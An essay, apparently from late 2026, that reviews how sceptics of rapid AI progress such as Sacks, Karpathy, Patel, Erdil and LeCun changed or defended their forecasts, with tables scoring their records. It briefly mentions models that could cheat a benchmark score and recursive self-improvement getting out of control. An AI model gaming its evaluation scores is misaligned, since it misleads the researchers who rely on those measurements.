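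## How those who predicted slow progress responded when it sped up

People who doubted that AI would advance quickly seemed to be right until the autumn of 2025, when new models did more than most of them had expected. Some changed their forecasts and some kept them. Others switched from saying that progress was slow to saying that it was fast but safe, which let them keep supporting the same policies.

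A changed claim is harder to judge than a changed forecast. The new claim may be true, and people often have several honest reasons for supporting one policy. But losing one of those reasons should normally make someone a little less sure of the policy, so it looks suspicious if they find a new reason and sound as confident as before.

### Sacks and Krishnan

David Sacks gave several reasons for rejecting "Doomer narratives" in his August 2025 post, and some have held up much better than others. His main reason, which Axios also took to be the post's big point, was that the leading models were close in ability and companies kept overtaking each other. This has largely held. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sacks was more accurate on this point than *AI 2027*, whose fictional company leads its rivals by months.

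In the post, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, Sacks wrote that models "must be heavily prompted", that people had to verify the output, and that they had to repeat the process many times to get anything of value. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were overhyped. Four months later, according to Wiblin, programmers were sharing whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt. By then, Sacks's claim about prompting was out of date, at least for programming. It is still unclear whether he was right about jobs, because programming is unusually easy for AI and people still have to check much of what it produces.

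The inference that AGI was no longer a near concern has held up worst. Sacks called AGI overhyped, and Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", but neither gave a date. Although AGI did not arrive within a year, governments plan further ahead than that. By November 2026 even Ege Erdil, one of the best-known defenders of long timelines, gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, which is surely high enough to make it a near concern.

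Sacks had written that the situation "could change", but instead of revising his view he moved to other arguments. At Davos in January 2026 he described American pessimism about AI as a "self-inflicted injury", Bove reports. In September he told CBS News that the fear was becoming a panic. By then he was also asking AI companies why they needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

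At the end of October, he said that Anthropic was pushing ahead extremely fast with recursive self-improvement, according to *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明* (历史的进城, 2026), a Chinese post on Sina Finance. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds better AI still, is the mechanism behind the "rapid take-off" that he had said in 2025 was not happening. He now argued that Dario Amodei's public call for a slower pace was an alibi that Anthropic could use if the process ever got out of control.

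Sacks had gone from treating recursive self-improvement as refuted to accusing a company of pursuing it too eagerly. The two positions can be consistent, because he did not say it would succeed, and a company can race towards something it will never reach. He also dismissed Amodei's letter as virtue signalling, arguing that Amodei must have known the whole world would never agree to slow down.

Sacks and Marc Andreessen are the clearest examples of people who changed their claims. Andreessen went from seeing a ceiling on AI's capabilities to announcing AGI. Krishnan is harder to classify. He attached no date, probability or condition to his statement, so he did not have to withdraw it after any particular event.

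### Karpathy's reversal

Of the people covered in this section, Andrej Karpathy changed his mind the fastest. In an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast published on 17 October 2025 under the title "AGI is still a decade away", he called AI agents slop and said they needed another decade of work. By December he was writing that "some powerful alien tool was handed around" and that an earthquake was shaking his profession.

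Wiblin's programme calls this a complete reversal, which is a little too strong. Karpathy's December post was about programming, and he withdrew only his verdict on coding agents. A reader could agree with all of it and still think AGI was ten years away, because an AI that writes excellent code may be unable to do most other jobs.

He changed his mind after trying the new tools himself, and he had no policy to defend. This suggests that he was honest, but also that his October forecast was poor, since much of what he had expected to take ten years arrived in two months.

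### Patel's two bets

In June, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AGI was not near (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast work such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated them five out of ten. He thought their main weakness was that they didn't learn from experience as an employee does. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

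Patel turned this argument into two bets at even odds. He bet that AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. Both dates are still ahead, so neither bet has failed. On 2 December 2025, just after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, he still called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" in an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025).

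By 13 November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) calls this "a wild claim" and says that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

Patel kept his old premise. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but "can't be my video editor". But he changed his mind about how much this matters. AI had advanced very quickly in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and he came to think that AI research is similar. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly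 it masters an unfamiliar video game. An AI that was good at improving such scores might discover how to make AI learn on the job, even though it couldn't learn that way itself.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a score that a model can't cheat is most of the work. Patel answered that past breakthroughs on narrow measures had proved widely useful. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. The answer is fair, but it relies on a famous success. Many methods must have raised one score without helping with anything else, and few people remember them.

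Patel first saw the argument that persuaded him 17 months before he accepted it. In a comment on the June 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that once AI could outdo human programmers, research would speed up so much that learning on the job might follow within the same year. Ryan Greenblatt commented that AI would probably automate AI research before it matched people at learning. Patel may have been waiting for evidence, which by the time he agreed included METR's study of Anthropic, or he may have been slow. Mowshowitz takes the harsher view, telling everyone who revised their timelines after that study, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago."

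Patel also didn't change his mind independently of the safety forecasters. He thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. Larsen may have given him good evidence, but Patel's agreement is not separate confirmation of the forecasters' view.

### Erdil's numbers

Erdil's predictions are the easiest of this group's to check, because he published probabilities and explained what would surprise him. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), written the month he helped launch Mechanize, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. He also considered a software-only singularity, in which AI multiplies the pace of progress by improving its own software, without many more chips. His test was a tenfold acceleration lasting at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

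| Date | Milestone | Erdil's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | US economic growth above 5% a year | Median of 2055 to 2060 |
| April 2025 | AI can do all remote work | Median of about 2045, with a 30% chance within ten years |
| April 2025 | Software-only singularity | About 10% within ten years |
| November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| November 2026 | Software-only singularity | 10 to 20% within three years |

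The first row comes from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* and the last two from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo. The medians are for different milestones. Erdil had moved his date up by about five years if "full automation" in 2026 meant only remote work, and by more if it also included physical work.

Erdil made a larger change to his estimate for the software-only singularity. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 3% over any three, and going from 3% to between 10 and 20% multiplies the odds by 3.5 to 8. Greenblatt's return to shorter timelines in April 2026 only about doubled his odds. Because Erdil started from a much lower probability, the same evidence could move him proportionally further and still leave him well below Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%.

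Erdil based his long timeline mainly on revenue. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. He multiplied this by four to estimate the world total, about $30 trillion, then cut it to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023 its growth had been closer to linear, adding about $20 billion to the annual rate every quarter, and he expected further slowing. The revenue of internet companies had doubled every year in the 1990s, then grown far more slowly after the dotcom crash.

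Nvidia's revenue has since grown faster than the straight-line projection, which would have put it at about $290 billion a year by the summer of 2026. The company reported $96 billion for one quarter that summer, equivalent to $384 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion would take 5.7 more doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen in early 2032, about when the optimistic version of Erdil's own calculation put it. But he had said he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, and less than two have passed.

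He also doubted that revenue per chip would rise much. Revenue per unit of computing power had been flat since ChatGPT came out, and he thought it might even fall by 2030. In 2025, however, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold, while Wiblin says the world's available computing power triples each year. That implies revenue per unit rose about 60%, although the comparison is rough because those companies use only part of the world's chips. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, also rose by half in the first months of 2026, even though it would normally have fallen.

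Erdil's financial interests don't explain his forecasts well. As a founder who wants to automate all work, he could have impressed investors with an early date, but he published a late one. But a late date also made it easier to defend his company to people who thought it was speeding up something dangerous. Mechanize benefited from fast progress in coding. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* reported in August 2026 that Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. By November Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. He had shortened his timelines but still thought it was too early to pause AI development.

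### LeCun and the missing ingredient

Yann LeCun claims that scaling language models won't produce human-level intelligence. To refute him, a company would have to build, mainly by scaling a language model, a system that can learn new jobs and deal with the physical world about as well as people do. No such system exists, and Patel's complaint about video editing suggests that something is still missing.

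A stronger claim, popular in 2025, was that AI couldn't do significant work until it had world models or could learn continually. Wiblin recounts how the arrival of Opus 4.5 proved this wrong for programming. LeCun is among those who kept their position, since his company still depends on it.

If language models become good enough at AI research, they may help invent the different kind of AI he thinks is necessary. His claim would still hold, but human-level AI might arrive as early as the people he disagrees with expect.

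### What would refute Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast that AI will spread slowly through the economy, so a higher benchmark score, or even a proof of a famous theorem, does not refute them. It would count against their forecast if organisations outside the software industry quickly let AI make important decisions, for example if most hospitals let it choose treatments without a doctor's approval by 2030.

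Adoption figures can test their forecast fairly soon. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If T is the number of years that a use of AI takes to go from 10% of organisations to 90%, the share after t years is roughly:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−4.39t/T))

| Time from 10% to 90% | Share after two years | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|
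| 10 years | 21% | 50% |
| 30 years | 13% | 19% |

Five years of consistent surveys would easily distinguish the two curves, and two years might be enough. The surveys would have to measure a specific and demanding use of AI, because an office that uses a chatbot once a month hasn't reorganised its work around AI.

Revenue is the best evidence against slow adoption. Wiblin thinks the AI companies' sales are probably growing faster than those of any previous industry of their size, and he calls the idea that AI is useless "a dead argument". Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed it was useless, and much of the growth comes from programmers, who can adopt a new tool without waiting for a regulator or rebuilding a factory. Patel puts information technology at about 1% of the economy and says that well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. So adoption can be extremely fast in programming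 and still be slow in most other work.

There is more evidence against their other claim, that AI research itself has to wait for lessons from real-world use. Patel's team tested a similar claim by comparing training datasets released between 2019 and 2026 with model designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which they could do inside the company.

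This is only a partial answer, because pre-training is one stage of building a model, and learning to run a shop or treat a patient may well require experience that nobody can generate in a data centre. A clear refutation would be an AI company whose progress sped up several times over, including on messy work, with little new information from outside. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is only partial evidence of this, because it applies mainly to well-defined tasks.

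### Comparing the records

| Speaker | Claim in 2025 | Evidence that would count against it | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | There is no takeoff, and AGI is overhyped | AI doing much of the research at a leading company | Changed claim: a company is racing towards self-improvement, and the fear is a panic |
| Krishnan | Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | Unclear, since he gave no date | No forecast to revise |
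| Karpathy | Agents are slop and need about a decade | Agents that do useful work unattended | Changed view of coding agents |
| Patel | Even odds of learning on the job by 2032 | AI that improves with experience as an employee does | Changed forecast: superintelligence by 2030 |
| Erdil | Median of about 2045 for all remote work | AI revenue doubling every year for eight years | Changed forecast: median of 2040 |
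| LeCun | Scaling language models won't reach human level | A scaled language model that learns like a person | No change |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will take decades to spread | Rapid adoption where mistakes are dangerous | Not refuted by benchmark gains |

Only Patel and Erdil attached probabilities to dates, and neither was campaigning against regulation. The people whose scepticism was most useful to opponents of regulation published no forecasts that a reader could score. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* similarly complains that most famous people in AI give no specific predictions or never update them. Its chart of 15 forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts includes Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, but not Sacks, Krishnan, LeCun, Narayanan or Kapoor.

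Safety advocates have done more than sceptics to hold themselves accountable for their forecasts. When coding agents beat its expectations, the AI Futures Project wrote that progress had been "faster than we expected" and published its new dates next to the old ones. Its forecasts had been too fast for 2025 and then looked too slow for 2026. The sceptics who gave numbers have mostly underestimated progress, but there are too few of them to establish a pattern, and most of their error comes from a few months of fast progress in 2026.

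Forecasters of every outlook lengthened their timelines when AI seemed disappointing and shortened them when it improved, and sceptics did so no more than safety forecasters did. According to FutureSearch, Benjamin Todd was the only person on the chart whose timeline shortened during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

Erdil and Kokotajlo have now made forecasts that readers can test against each other. Patel reports that they differ mainly over whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Assuming 60% for Kokotajlo, his squared error will be 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, compared with 0.64 and 0.04 for Erdil. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that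 fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated by then.
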